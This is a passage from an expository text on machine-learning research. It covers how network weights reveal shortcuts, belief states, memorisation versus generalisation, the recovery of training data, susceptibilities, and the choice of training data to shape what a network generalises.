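The weights can reveal a shortcut that ordinary test accuracy doesn't show. One network classified photographs by whether the person wore lipstick, with 90.79% accuracy, but the diagonal of WᵀW in its first layer was largest around the eyes. Replacing the lips in every test photo with those of one person reduced accuracy by only 3.66 percentage points. Replacing the eyes instead reduced it by 27.22 points, to slightly better than chance. Eye make-up and lipstick presumably occur together in the training photos, so the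 network would be unreliable on photos where they don't.

The weights can also help show which features the learned rule uses, which we need to know to apply the guarantee for sparse rules. If every first-layer weight on a pixel is zero, that pixel cannot affect the output, even if its colour never appeared in training. Small weights don't ensure this, because a large enough input can still make them matter. Weights can also be misleading for features that never varied in training. If an input was 0 in every training example, the data never changed its weights, so they keep their random starting values unless weight decay shrinks them.

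Beaglehole, Mitliagkas and Agarwala (2024), in *Feature learning as alignment*, explain the usual agreement as a consequence of how gradient descent aligns weights with gradients. But the ansatz isn't a law, and Tansley and colleagues give counterexamples in non-linear networks that fit their training data as closely as one likes. Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, derived an exact alternative. When training with weight decay of strength λ has settled, the pull of weight decay on W balances the pull of the data. Multiplying this balance by Wᵀ gives

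WᵀW = −(1/λ) · average of (∂loss/∂h)hᵀ,

where h is the layer's input and ∂loss/∂h is how the loss changes with it.

One experiment separated the two relations with a dataset that had four inputs and the correct answer 0.02x₁x₂ + x₃x₄. Almost every example was (1, 1, 0, 0), and only one in 100,000 came from a varied set. On the common example, changing x₃ or x₄ alone has no effect because the other is 0, so the average gradient is largest for x₁ and x₂. But the trained network put most of its weight on x₃ and x₄, whose term has a coefficient 50 times as large. The cosine similarity with WᵀW was 0.994 for the exact relation and below 0.068 for the average gradient.

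The dataset is artificial, but it shows that an average gradient, like an average loss, can miss what matters only in rare examples. If x₃ and x₄ varied freely in the test data, the output would depend mainly on them, and the weights indicate this dependence better than the gradients do. The exact relation requires weight decay and holds only once training has settled, and its correlation with the weights was low for most of training.

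### The current belief and the rule for updating it

Text and other sequences have structure that word pairs don't capture. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models, which are processes that move at random between hidden states and emit a token at each move. An observer who knows the process but sees only the tokens can calculate the probability of each hidden state. These probabilities together are the observer's belief.

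One of their examples repeats a 0, a 1 and a random digit for ever. An observer who starts at an unknown point gives each of the three positions a probability of one third. After a 1, the random digit comes next with probability 2/3, and the fixed 0 with probability 1/3. If the next token is also a 1, it must have been the random digit, so the observer is certain that a 0 follows. In general, the belief η changes after token x to

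η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (sum of the entries of ηT⁽ˣ⁾),

where the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ contains the probability of each move between states that emits x.

For the main experiment, the researchers chose a process with three states and three tokens. Each belief is a point in a triangle, and the possible beliefs form a fractal. A linear map from the 64 numbers in the transformer's last layer to the correct beliefs reproduced this fractal. The map also worked on inputs not used to fit it, and it failed when the researchers shuffled the beliefs among the inputs.

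In a second process, different beliefs can give the same prediction for the next token but different predictions for later tokens. The transformer represented such beliefs differently, though the information was spread over several layers. Distances between its representations matched distances between beliefs (R² of 0.95) far better than they matched differences in next-token predictions (R² of 0.31). The transformer had therefore learned information about later tokens from training only on next-token prediction.

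A belief changes with every token, so a network has to hold it in its activations, the numbers it computes for a particular input. The matrices T⁽ˣ⁾ are the same for every sequence, so what the network has learned about them must be in the weights. *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* (2025) makes a similar distinction between the temporary associations that attention builds from the prompt and the permanent ones that the feed-forward layers store.

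Shai and colleagues found the beliefs but didn't test how the network updates them. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, looked for the update rule in the weights of a one-layer transformer. Attention handles all positions in parallel, so it can't update the belief one token at a time. Instead, it starts from the long-run average belief and adds a separate correction for each earlier token, as if that token were the only evidence. The feed-forward layer then turns the sum into a close approximation of the correct belief.

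For the three-state process, the formula predicts that a token's influence shrinks by a factor of 1 − 3x with each step back, where x is the probability of switching to each of the other states. When x is 0.15, the factor is 0.55, so the influence falls to about 5% after five steps. The trained attention weights closely followed this pattern. The vectors that attention passed on for the three tokens pointed towards the three corners of the triangle. We can therefore read from the network how quickly old evidence about the process becomes useless.

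This suggests that a network trained with x at 0.15 would forget too quickly if x changed to 0.05. It would presumably keep multiplying the weight of old evidence by 0.55 at each step, when the correct factor would be 0.85. The theory makes no prediction for sequences the process cannot produce. In the repeating process, for example, a third 1 in a row makes every entry of ηT⁽ˣ⁾ zero, so the formula divides zero by zero.

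A single belief over the joint state of many processes soon needs too many dimensions to track. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on tokens that each combined the outputs of five small processes, without showing it how they were combined. A belief over all joint states would need 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while five separate beliefs need two each, or ten in total. In the trained transformer, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in activations. The embedding matrix, which is part of the weights, had about 12 significant modes, the number needed to record the five outputs separately.

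In another test, the researchers randomly replaced some tokens, so that separate beliefs no longer captured everything useful for prediction. The networks still came to use about ten dimensions within hundreds of training steps. When many tokens were replaced, the networks later used more dimensions, which recovered the lost information. Shai and colleagues interpret this as a built-in bias toward dividing the world into parts.

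Such a preference could help outside the training data, because a network that tracks parts separately can represent a combination of beliefs that never occurred in training. The benefit is limited in this setup, because a new combination of outputs would be a token the network had never seen, with an embedding that training had not adapted to the token's parts. Measuring the benefit would require leaving some combinations out of training and testing the network on them.

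All the belief experiments described here used small transformers and artificial processes. The processes in the first study had at most five hidden states and three tokens, and the largest networks in the factored study represented each position with 480 numbers. For natural language, an exact belief would need more dimensions than a network has, so a large model could hold only a compressed version. Researchers also don't know the hidden states behind ordinary text, so they can't calculate in advance which shape to look for.

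## Checking whether a network learned its examples or the distribution behind them

A network can do well on its training data by storing the examples or by learning the distribution that produced them. Testing a classifier on new labelled photos from the same source usually shows which it did, because stored answers don't help with new photos. Networks that generate images are harder to test, because a generated image has no correct answer to compare it with, and one that looks original may be an unrecognised copy of a training image.

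### Two halves of one dataset

In training, a diffusion model learns to estimate original photographs from copies with random noise added. To generate an image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time.

In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) trained two networks on separate sets of 80-by-80-pixel face photographs, with no images in common, then had both generate images from the same noise. The outputs should match if both networks have learned the same distribution, but differ if each has stored its own examples.

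| Images in each set | What the two networks generated |
|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Near-copies of their own training images |
| 1,000 | Faces similar to a training image, with distortions |
| 100,000 | Nearly identical faces, unlike the images in either training set |

For 32-by-32-pixel images of bedrooms, 20,000 images in each set were enough for the outputs to match. The researchers had removed near-duplicates, because images shared by both sets could alone have made the outputs match. Larger images needed more training examples, but the number of examples grew more slowly than the number of pixels. Even with 100,000 faces, the two networks sometimes generated different people from the same starting noise.

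Agreement shows that the result no longer depends on which examples a network received, but both networks could still be wrong in the same way. Kadkhodaie and colleagues showed such an error by shuffling the pixels of every face in the same random order. A perfect model would do equally well on these images, because it could undo the shuffling. The network did much worse, since its design favours smooth patterns that follow the outlines in a picture. *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* (2025) found further evidence of this bias in convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, but a transformer that generates images didn't appear to have it. The numbers in the table may therefore differ for other designs.

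The test also can't detect what is missing from both sets. Two networks trained on separate halves of a collection of photos of shelter cats taken during the day might agree perfectly and still never generate a cat at night.

### New images as mosaics of old patches

A diffusion model that fitted its training set perfectly could only produce copies, as Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, explain. Suppose the model receives a noisy image y, and the noise has standard deviation σ. If the originals can only be the training images x₁, x₂ and so on, the best estimate of the original is

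Σ wᵢxᵢ, where wᵢ is proportional to exp(−‖y − xᵢ‖²/2σ²).

The weight wᵢ is the probability that y is a noisy version of training image i. Suppose there are two training images of one pixel each, black (0) and white (1), and y is 0.6. The probability that y came from the white image is 52% when σ is 1, 92% when σ is 0.2 and over 99.99% when σ is 0.1. As the noise falls, the weight of one training image approaches 1 and the model reproduces that image. The estimate that uses these weights has the lowest possible training loss, so a model can produce something new only if its training loss stays above that minimum.

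Convolutional networks have two limitations. They change each pixel based only on nearby pixels, and they treat a patch the same way wherever it occurs in the image. Kamb and Ganguli calculated the best estimate possible under each limitation.

| Restriction | What the model generates |
|---|---|
| None | Copies of training images |
| Same treatment everywhere | Copies, possibly shifted sideways or up and down |
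| Nearby pixels only | Mosaics of patches from different training images, each in its original position |
| Both | Mosaics of patches from any position |

They also proved that each pixel in a finished mosaic has the value at the centre of whichever training patch most resembles the patch around it. If the training set consists of one black and one white image and the model uses 3×3 patches, every pixel must have the majority colour of its own patch. Vertical stripes two pixels wide satisfy this, because each pixel has the same colour as six of the nine in its patch. Stripes one pixel wide don't, because only three of the nine match. Two training images can therefore produce a huge number of new ones.

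To test the theory, Kamb and Ganguli ran the formula and the trained convolutional networks from the same starting noise and compared the resulting images. On four collections of small images, the median r² for the best-matched network was between 0.94 and 0.96, where 1 is a perfect match. They took only the patch size from the trained networks, which shrinks as an image takes shape, to less than about five pixels near the end.

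Networks trained on pictures of clothing sometimes generated trousers with three legs, a familiar fault of image generators. The formula predicted the same mistakes, because when each part of a picture depends only on a small patch around it, nothing keeps the number of legs consistent across distant parts. These trousers are original, but they lie outside the support of the distribution of clothing photos. A new image is therefore evidence against copying, but much weaker evidence that the network has learned the right distribution.

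The mosaic theory may also help explain why networks trained on two different sets of faces agree. Each face occurs in only one set, but once the sets are large, a small patch of cheek or hair probably has a close match in both.

The theory is less accurate for networks with attention, which can relate distant parts of an image. For one such network the median r² was 0.77, compared with 0.48 for a model that only copies training images. The network often seemed to turn the predicted mosaic into a more coherent object, and nobody yet has a full theory of how attention does this.

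### Choosing among known tasks or solving new ones

A language model can learn a task from examples in its prompt, and here too it may have stored the tasks it trained on or learned a general method. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained transformers on prompts of up to 16 input-answer pairs. Each input x was a list of eight numbers, and the answer was w·x plus noise, where w was a hidden rule. They drew a fixed set of M rules at random and used only those in training.

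There are two ideal strategies for such prompts. The first weighs the M known rules by how well they fit the examples. The second is ridge regression, which can estimate any rule:

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy,

where X contains the inputs, y the answers, and σ² is the variance of the noise.

Suppose each rule is a single slope, training used only the slopes 2 and −1, and σ² is 0.25. A prompt contains the points (1, 1) and (2, 2), and the true slope is 1, so the right answer for an input of 3 is 3. The first strategy picks a slope of 2, because it fits the points better than −1, and predicts 6. Ridge regression estimates a slope of 5/5.25, or about 0.95, and predicts 2.86.

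The first strategy has the lowest possible loss on the rules used in training. With up to about 64 rules, the transformer behaved as if it used this strategy, and it did poorly on new rules. With more rules, it moved towards ridge regression. Below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 rules, more prompts per rule brought it closer to the first strategy, but above the threshold they brought it closer to ridge regression. Above the threshold, it also did almost as well as possible on new rules. Like the image generators, it generalised by fitting its training sample imperfectly, so its training loss was higher than it could have been.

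The threshold depends on the model and how it is trained. For a smaller transformer it was about 2,900 rules. Weight decay lowered it, while extra layers or wider embeddings raised it. With up to 1,024 rules, the small model first moved closer to ridge regression and then away from it, as Turnbull and Simon's kernel model did. The time it took to get closest grew roughly as M^0.47, where M is the number of rules, so four times as many rules took about twice as long.

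The new rules in these tests came from the same distribution as the training rules. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard and colleagues (2025) instead took the training rules from one part of the space of possible rules and tested the model on the rest. Transformers trained on a narrow range of directions could solve only problems within that range, but when the range was wide enough, they could solve problems in every direction. The spread of the training rules therefore matters as well as their number.

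*Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports a less optimistic result. Its transformers did poorly on mathematical functions unlike those in training, and seemed to pick a kind of function they had been trained on and adjust it to the examples in the prompt. The two results are compatible, because a linear rule in a new direction is still linear. A model that has learned to fit straight lines can fit a new line, but it would presumably also fit a line to points from a parabola.

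### How much a network can store

The tests so far examine a network's outputs. In 2025 Morris and colleagues measured storage more directly by training language models on random strings. These contain no pattern to learn, so any improvement over guessing must come from storing the strings. As the number of strings grew, the total stored levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. At that rate, a model with a billion weights can hold about 450 megabytes. Models trained on real text filled this capacity with details of particular examples. When the dataset was too large to fit, they stored less about each text and relied more on general patterns.

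The face experiment gives a rough check on this explanation. Its networks had 7.6 million weights. If they could store 3.6 bits per weight, which is uncertain because that figure comes from a different kind of network, they would have room for 34 kilobytes per image with 100 training images, 3.4 kilobytes with 1,000 and 34 bytes with 100,000. An uncompressed colour image of that size takes up 19 kilobytes. The networks copied their training images only when they had room to store them.

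Capacity per example is an average, though, so it can't show which examples a network has stored. A model with room for 34 bytes per image could still store a few images completely.

Asking a language model for a fact isn't a reliable test of whether it has stored the fact either. A model trained on "The capital of X is Y" may complete that sentence correctly but fail after "The capital of X:". In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) first trained one model on facts in five formats and another on the same facts only as statements. They then taught both models new facts, always as statements. Both models could complete the new statements almost equally well, but their performance on the other formats differed sharply. Changing a model's internal state just before the answer could also make it retrieve a fact it had otherwise failed to produce. A wrong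 answer is therefore weak evidence that the fact is missing from the weights.

### Finding stored examples in the weights

Sometimes the training examples can be worked out from the weights alone. In 2022 Haim and colleagues used a theoretical result about certain classifiers with two classes. If training continues until the loss is almost zero, the weights approach, up to a scaling factor,

w = Σ λᵢyᵢ∇f(xᵢ),

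where yᵢ is the label of example i (1 or −1), and ∇f(xᵢ) is how the network's output for that example changes with each weight. The number λᵢ is above zero only for the examples closest to the boundary between the classes. The researchers searched for images and values of λ that satisfied the equation, and recovered many recognisable training images from small networks trained on a few hundred pictures. The method favours borderline examples, so an image that it fails to recover may still have influenced the network.

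Large language models have far too much training data for this. In 2025, a second team led by Morris tried something easier. They compared a model's weights before and after fine-tuning, then searched public web pages for texts that would move the weights in the same direction. On a news classification task, a model trained on the selected texts was 80% accurate, compared with 65% for randomly chosen texts and 88% for the real training data. The selected texts weren't the originals, so the method recovered some information about the training distribution from the weights without recovering the training examples.

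Merullo and colleagues (2025) tried to separate stored examples from shared computation inside the weights. They used the curvature of the loss, or how steeply the loss rises as the weights move in a given direction. Suppose moving the weights in one direction raises the loss by 1 on one text out of a million, and moving them in another raises it by 0.01 on every text. The average loss rises by only a millionth in the first case, but by 0.01 in the second. Averaged over all texts, the loss is therefore much flatter in directions that serve one memorised text than in directions that serve many.

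When the researchers removed the flattest directions from language models, the models lost much of their ability to recite training text. They could still reason logically and answer questions about a passage in the prompt, but they became worse at recalling facts and at arithmetic. Arithmetic follows general rules, so its decline is evidence against equating flat directions with memorisation. It may rely on directions that few other tasks use, which would make those directions look flat whether or not the model had memorised the sums. The method separates widely used computation from specialised computation, which includes more than reciting memorised text.

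### Learning a rule and its exceptions

Many tasks require both a rule and stored facts. Most English verbs form the past tense with "-ed", but a speaker also has to remember "went". *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, Physical Review X, 2026) studies a mathematically solvable version of this problem. Each input is a list of d random numbers. A hidden linear rule labels most inputs 1 or −1, but a share ε of the inputs, the "facts", have random labels. The learner isn't told which inputs are facts, but it has to apply the rule to new inputs and reproduce the random labels it saw in training.

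A linear model can't both learn the rule and fit the facts. If it learned the rule exactly, it would get half of the facts wrong, because their labels have nothing to do with the rule. Changing its weights to fit the facts would move it away from the rule.

Kernel regression, introduced earlier as a simplified model of very wide networks, can do both. Its output for an input is Σ cᵢK(ρᵢ), where ρᵢ is the input's similarity to training example i, K is the kernel, and training sets the numbers cᵢ. Farné and colleagues show that, for this problem, a broad class of kernels behaves like

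K(ρ) = aρ + bρ².

With 10,000 dimensions, two unrelated inputs have a similarity of about 0.01, which squares to 0.0001. For a new input, the squared term is therefore almost zero, and the output depends on the linear term, which encodes the rule. But a training input has a similarity of 1 to itself, which squaring doesn't shrink, so the squared term can correct the output for that one example. The network can therefore use its spare capacity to memorise individual examples with little effect on its other outputs.

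The balance between a and b determines how well this works. If a is too large, the learner needs a penalty on complicated functions to find the rule well, and the penalty makes it forget facts. If b is too large, it remembers every fact but learns the rule less accurately. For training with squared error, the best ratio is

a/b = 1 / (π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1).

The best ratio is 1.06 when a tenth of the examples are facts and 0.19 when half of them are. At this ratio, the learner recalls every fact and makes as few errors on new inputs as any kernel in this class can with squared error. With a tenth of the examples as facts and about 2.2 examples per dimension, it misclassifies 20.84% of new inputs, compared with 20.08% for the best possible learner, which is given the process that generated the data but not the rule or which labels are random. With hinge loss, no kernel is best at both recalling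 facts and classifying new inputs, though the compromise is similar.

The relative gap widens with more data. The kernel's error falls in proportion to 1/√n, while the best possible error falls in proportion to 1/n, so a hundred times as many examples reduce the first tenfold and the second a hundredfold. Farné and colleagues leave open whether any network can reach the faster rate and still remember the facts. Saravanan studies a version of this question for transformers that learn their own features in *Bayes-Optimal Coexistence via Fact Localizability in Trainable-Feature Decoder-Only Transformers*, and proves that the added error from remembering the facts equals a measure of how well the network can isolate them from the rule.

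Farné and colleagues also tried the task on real photographs. Cats had the label 1, dogs had −1, and 1,228 of the 6,144 training images were cars with random labels. The researchers froze all but the last layer of each network, then refitted that layer with penalties of different strengths. When the frozen layers were random and untrained, the penalty strength that worked best on new cats and dogs produced the wrong label for many of the cars. A trained four-layer network reproduced every car label at its best penalty strength, and it was also much better at telling cats from dogs.

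This experiment is easier than the theoretical problem in one respect. Cars look nothing like cats or dogs, so a network can store the cars' labels in a separate part of its representation. In the theory, the facts come from the same distribution as the other inputs, just as "go" looks like a regular verb. A harder test would give random labels to some of the cats.

*Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence* describes two-layer networks trained on modular arithmetic, the kind used for clock times, with many wrong answers among the training examples. The networks memorised the wrong answers faster than they learned the right ones. They still formed an internal structure that followed the arithmetic rule, but reproducing the wrong answers kept that structure from fully affecting the output. Testing only the outputs would therefore have underestimated how much of the rule the networks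 had learned.

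## Measuring how the weights respond when the data distribution changes

A network's outputs don't always show everything it has learned, and formulas for interpreting its weights directly exist only for simple cases. We can instead shift the training distribution slightly and see which parts of the network respond. If adding computer code to the training text mainly affects one attention head, that head is probably involved in processing code. Retraining the network for every possible shift would take far too much computation, but a result from statistical physics lets us estimate the response from the original network alone.

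### From a shift to a covariance

Suppose the training distribution is q, and we want to know the effect of adding some of a probe distribution q′, such as computer code. We mix the two:

q_h = (1 − h)q + hq′,

where h is the share of the probe. Let A(w) be any property of the weights that we can calculate. The theory uses the posterior, which is proportional to exp(−nL(w)) times the prior. The susceptibility of A is the rate at which its posterior average changes as h rises from zero.

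Mixing in the probe changes the loss from L to L + hΔL, where ΔL(w) is the loss on the probe minus the loss on the original data. This multiplies the probability of each setting by exp(−nhΔL(w)), before we rescale the probabilities to add up to 1. Settings that do relatively well on the probe gain probability and the others lose it. The average of A therefore changes only if A tends to be higher or lower in the settings that gain. For small h, this gives

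susceptibility = −n · Cov(A, ΔL),

where the covariance measures how A and ΔL vary together under the original posterior. Physicists call this the fluctuation–dissipation theorem, and Elliott and Murfet (2026), in *Susceptibilities and Patterning*, derive it for both physics and machine learning. Papers on neural networks usually divide the result by n, which only changes the units.

We can see that the two sides agree in a model with one weight, w. Suppose w estimates the average of some numbers whose true average is 2, the loss for a number x is ½(x − w)², and n is 100. With a flat prior, the posterior is a bell curve centred on 2 with a variance of 0.01. The probe always gives 5, and the property A is w.

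The direct way to measure the response is to retrain on the mixture. If a fraction h of the data comes from the probe, the mixture's average is 2(1 − h) + 5h = 2 + 3h, so the centre of the posterior rises by 3 per unit of h. With 10% probe data, the centre moves from 2 to 2.3.

The other method uses only the original posterior, so it needs no retraining. Up to a constant, ΔL is ½(5 − w)² − ½(2 − w)², which simplifies to −3w plus a constant. The covariance of w with −3w is −3 times the variance of w, or −0.03. Multiplying by −100 gives 3 again. In this example the response is exactly proportional to h, but in a neural network the formula gives only the initial slope.

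Researchers can't calculate a network's posterior exactly, so they sample weights near the trained ones with the same noisy training steps they use to estimate the LLC. They record A and the losses at each step and calculate the covariance from these records.

Elliott and Murfet use the Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets that point up or down and tend to align with their neighbours, to illustrate how covariances can reveal hidden structure. They divided a 20-by-20 grid with a wall that had a single gap, chose one magnet on the left, and measured how its direction covaried with the total for each half. At moderate temperatures, its covariance with its own half was more than 25 times its covariance with the other half. An observer who couldn't see the wall could have inferred it from this difference. Near the temperature at which the whole grid starts to align, the ratio fell towards 1, so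 the wall was detectable only at some temperatures.

### Attention heads in a small language model

*Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to a transformer with 3 million weights, trained to predict text from the Pile, a large collection from many sources. The transformer has two layers of eight attention heads each. For each head, the property A was the rise in loss when only that head's weights vary and all others stay at their trained values. The average of A is related to an LLC for the head alone, so its susceptibility roughly measures how a shift in the data changes the head's complexity.

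The probes were 13 parts of the Pile, including computer code, patents, legal opinions and emails. The susceptibilities of every head to every probe form a table called the response matrix. Baker and colleagues also made a more detailed version that used single tokens in context as probes, with 20,000 from each dataset. A head's response to a dataset is the average of its responses to the individual tokens.

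The sign of a susceptibility, measured relative to the head's average, suggests whether the head helps to predict a token or suppresses it. If a change to the head's weights that raises the overall loss also tends to make the token less probable, the susceptibility is negative and the head was presumably helping to predict the token. If the change tends to make the token more probable, the susceptibility is positive and the head was presumably suppressing it.

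Baker and colleagues rescaled the detailed matrix and split it into modes, separately for each layer. The strongest mode accounted for 95% of the variance in the first layer and 99% in the second. It was nearly the same for every head and mostly separated the starts of words from their ends.

The second mode separated the model's induction circuit, a group of heads that predict repetitions, from its other heads. If "Ada Lovelace" occurs early in a text, the circuit raises the probability of "Lovelace" after the next "Ada". In this model, two heads in the second layer do this with the help of three in the first. All five had the opposite sign to the other eleven heads in the second mode. The same separation appeared in all four copies of the model that the researchers trained. A third mode seemed to involve closing brackets, though less clearly.

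Earlier work had already identified the induction circuit in this model, so the researchers could check their result against it. Recovering the circuit from covariances is good evidence that the method detects real structure. It is weaker evidence that the method would reveal an unknown circuit, because the second mode accounted for less than 2% of the variance in either layer, and a researcher who didn't know the answer might have ignored it.

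When A is the loss on one test example and the probe is one training example, the susceptibility is a Bayesian form of the influence function, an older method for estimating how training on one example affects the prediction for another.

### The distribution that the measurements can resolve

Like the earlier table of animals and plants, text has modes. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (Chen and Murfet, 2025) defines them by applying singular value decomposition to the probabilities of each continuation in each context. Suppose there are only two contexts, equally common, and two continuations.

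| Context | Next comes a capitalised word | Next comes a new line |
|---|---|---|
| End of a sentence in a novel | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| End of a sentence in an email | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The stronger mode gives each continuation a probability of 0.5 in both contexts. The weaker mode, a fifth as strong, adds or subtracts 0.1, which distinguishes novels from emails. Without it, every entry in the table is 0.5, so novels and emails no longer differ. Chen and Murfet use the term "effective true distribution" for what remains after the weak modes are dropped. It keeps the main patterns of the text but loses finer statistical detail.

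Under certain assumptions, estimates of the local learning coefficient (LLC) are provably insensitive to modes of the data distribution below a threshold that depends on the data. The estimates therefore describe how complex a solution is relative to an effective distribution that leaves out those modes, rather than the true distribution.

In practice, the estimate is a multiplier times the average rise in loss during sampling. Baker and colleagues used a multiplier of 30, so a pattern in the text that can change the loss by at most 0.0001 can change their estimate by only about 0.003. A larger multiplier would make weaker patterns count for more, so Chen and Murfet describe this setting, known as the inverse temperature, as a dial for the resolution of the measurement.

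The theorem assumes that the model hardly responds to the weak modes, for instance that they have little effect on its gradients. This is reasonable for a small model, but the theorem's conclusion depends heavily on it. The assumption also needs checking for each model, since a larger one may have learned patterns that a smaller one has not.

The result adds another meaning to "the training distribution". The term can mean the population that supplied the data, the finite dataset, or the coarser distribution that measurements of the weights reflect. Two training sets that differ only in weak modes are the same distribution in this last sense, even if a classifier could easily tell them apart. Susceptibilities rely on the same kind of sampling, so they probably have a similar limit.

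Coarse measurements are useful for finding a network's main structures, but they can't rule out differences in behaviour on rare inputs. For example, an LLC estimate at this resolution would probably not distinguish the two models described earlier, which differed only on a millionth of the distribution. Anyone who uses such a measurement to support a claim about generalisation should therefore report its settings along with the training population.

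### Which distinctions a model makes

Nobody can calculate all the modes of real text, because that would require the true probability of every continuation. Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, instead looked for signs of them in a model's responses. They took 780,000 tokens, each with its context, from the 13 parts of the Pile. For each token, they calculated the susceptibility of every attention head in Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million weights. This gives each token a list of numbers, one per head, and tokens with similar lists are close together.

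The theory gives a reason to expect groups. A token's susceptibility is a sum over pairs of modes, minus an average:

susceptibility = Σ (how far the pair explains this token) × (the model's response to the pair) − average.

The first factor depends only on the data and the second only on the model. Two tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons should therefore have similar susceptibilities. Tokens that differ only in a mode to which the model doesn't respond will also have similar susceptibilities.

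The researchers linked each token to its nearest neighbours and found 510 clusters, which are groups with many links between their own tokens and few to other tokens. One contains the exponent 2 in mathematical expressions, another the full stops in abbreviations like "U.S.", and another the words "True" and "False". The same symbol can belong to different clusters depending on its use. An asterisk that means multiplication is in a different cluster from one that marks emphasis, and a decimal point is in a different cluster from the full stop at the end of a sentence.

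These clusters divide the training text by distinctions the model makes, so they may be more useful than human-chosen categories for judging whether an input is familiar to it. Half of the clusters matched features that sparse autoencoders had found in a larger model, Pythia-70M. The clusters also remained coherent in models with up to 1.4 billion weights. The link from clusters to modes is still a hypothesis, because the modes are unknown.

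### Predictions about physical data

Physical data often come with a natural quantity to vary. In *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer with 15 million weights on 16-by-16 grids whose sites were either occupied or empty. Every grid percolated, meaning that a connected path of occupied sites ran from bottom to top. Each site had probability h of being occupied before the researchers discarded grids without such a path, and the training data mixed distributions with h ranging from 0.35 to 0.6.

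The transformer predicted the sites one at a time. Most of its loss came from sites that made no difference to whether the grid percolated, so the overall susceptibility mainly showed how well the model had adjusted to different values of h. The researchers therefore also calculated the part due to critical sites, those that, given the sites already seen, must be occupied for a path to exist. This part was always positive and larger for smaller h. They took this to mean that sparse grids would teach the model about percolation faster.

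Retraining confirmed the prediction. Models trained on mixtures with a larger share of sparse grids learned to generate tall connected clusters sooner, and those trained with a larger share of dense grids learned to do so later. This result was less clear from simpler diagnostics, such as the loss or the size of its gradient at each value of h.

Where no natural quantity exists, Hitchcock and colleagues suggest creating one with

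q_h(x) proportional to q(x) · exp(hψ(x)),

where ψ(x) is any suitable number that describes an example. In their second experiment, a transformer predicted the motion of particles in a box, and ψ was the total force of all collisions. If h is 0.1, a state with a total force of 10 becomes about 2.7 times as common relative to one without collisions. This is a convenient way to specify a shift, because it doesn't require a second dataset.

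Early in training, the susceptibility for the attention heads was positive, so more collisions would have raised their expected loss. It turned negative at about the time the model's errors on colliding particles fell rapidly. The susceptibility for the whole network showed no such change. Seeing either result required a good choice of what to measure, which was the critical sites for the grids and the attention heads for the particles.

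### Choosing data to produce a chosen change

The calculation can also run in the opposite direction. Wang and Murfet use the name "patterning" for the problem of finding training data that lead to a desired form of generalisation. Let μ be a list of posterior averages, such as one for each attention head, and let h now be a list of the amounts of several probes. For small changes,

dμ = χ dh,

where χ is the response matrix, up to a constant factor. To produce a chosen change dμ, they use

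dh = χ† dμ,

where χ† is the pseudo-inverse of χ. If several changes to the data would work, it selects the smallest, as measured by the sum of the squared amounts. If none would work, it gives the closest approximation.

In the one-weight example, suppose we have two probes, one that always gives 5 and one that always gives 6. The weight's responses to them are 3 and 4. To raise the weight from 2 to 2.5, we use the pseudo-inverse solution, which is 6% of the first probe and 8% of the second, since 3 × 0.06 + 4 × 0.08 = 0.5. The new average is 0.86 × 2 + 0.06 × 5 + 0.08 × 6 = 2.5.

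Each mode of χ pairs a pattern in the data with a pattern across the network's heads. Giving more weight to the pattern in the data strengthens the paired pattern across the heads. If the pairing is weak, this takes a large change in the data, and some target patterns cannot be produced by any mixture of the available probes.

Wang and Murfet first used this to control the induction circuit of the 3-million-weight transformer. Every token had a score on the second mode, and the tokens with strongly negative scores were mostly repetitions. They retrained the model with the loss on these tokens multiplied by 0, 1, 2 or 4, using four random starting points for each multiplier.

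With a multiplier of 0, induction heads almost entirely failed to form, and the heads' susceptibility to repetitions was about a tenth of its usual size. With a multiplier of 2 or 4, the circuit formed earlier and copied more strongly. Ordinarily trained models usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with a multiplier of 4 often had three. The intervention wasn't perfectly targeted, because suppressing repetitions also changed the susceptibilities to numbers, parts of words and opening brackets.

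The susceptibilities showed which tokens to change. This is more interesting than the model's failure to learn to predict repetitions, which is expected when its training ignores them. It would be useful to test whether the susceptibilities select tokens any better than a simple rule that picks out repeated phrases.

### Selecting a rule for brackets

The second experiment leaves less room for other explanations. It used the earlier bracket task, in which comparing counts and checking nesting both fit all the training data. In that case, the posterior favours the solution with the lower LLC. Wang and Murfet therefore used 30 models that covered the range of behaviours to measure how giving more weight to each training string would change the LLC of each solution.

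Almost-nested strings, which would be properly nested without an extra pair of closing brackets at the end, were predicted to raise the LLC of the nesting solution. Almost-equal strings, which have one extra pair of identical brackets and tend to close brackets before opening them, were predicted to raise the LLC of the counting solution. Wang and Murfet added many strings of one type or the other to the training data and trained 100 new models on each version. Every test string had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but was incorrectly nested, so a model scores 100% if it checks nesting and 0% if it compares counts.

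| Training data | Example of an added string | Average score on the test |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 31.0% |
| More almost-nested strings | (())())) | 0.4% |
| More almost-equal strings |))(()) | 49.7% |

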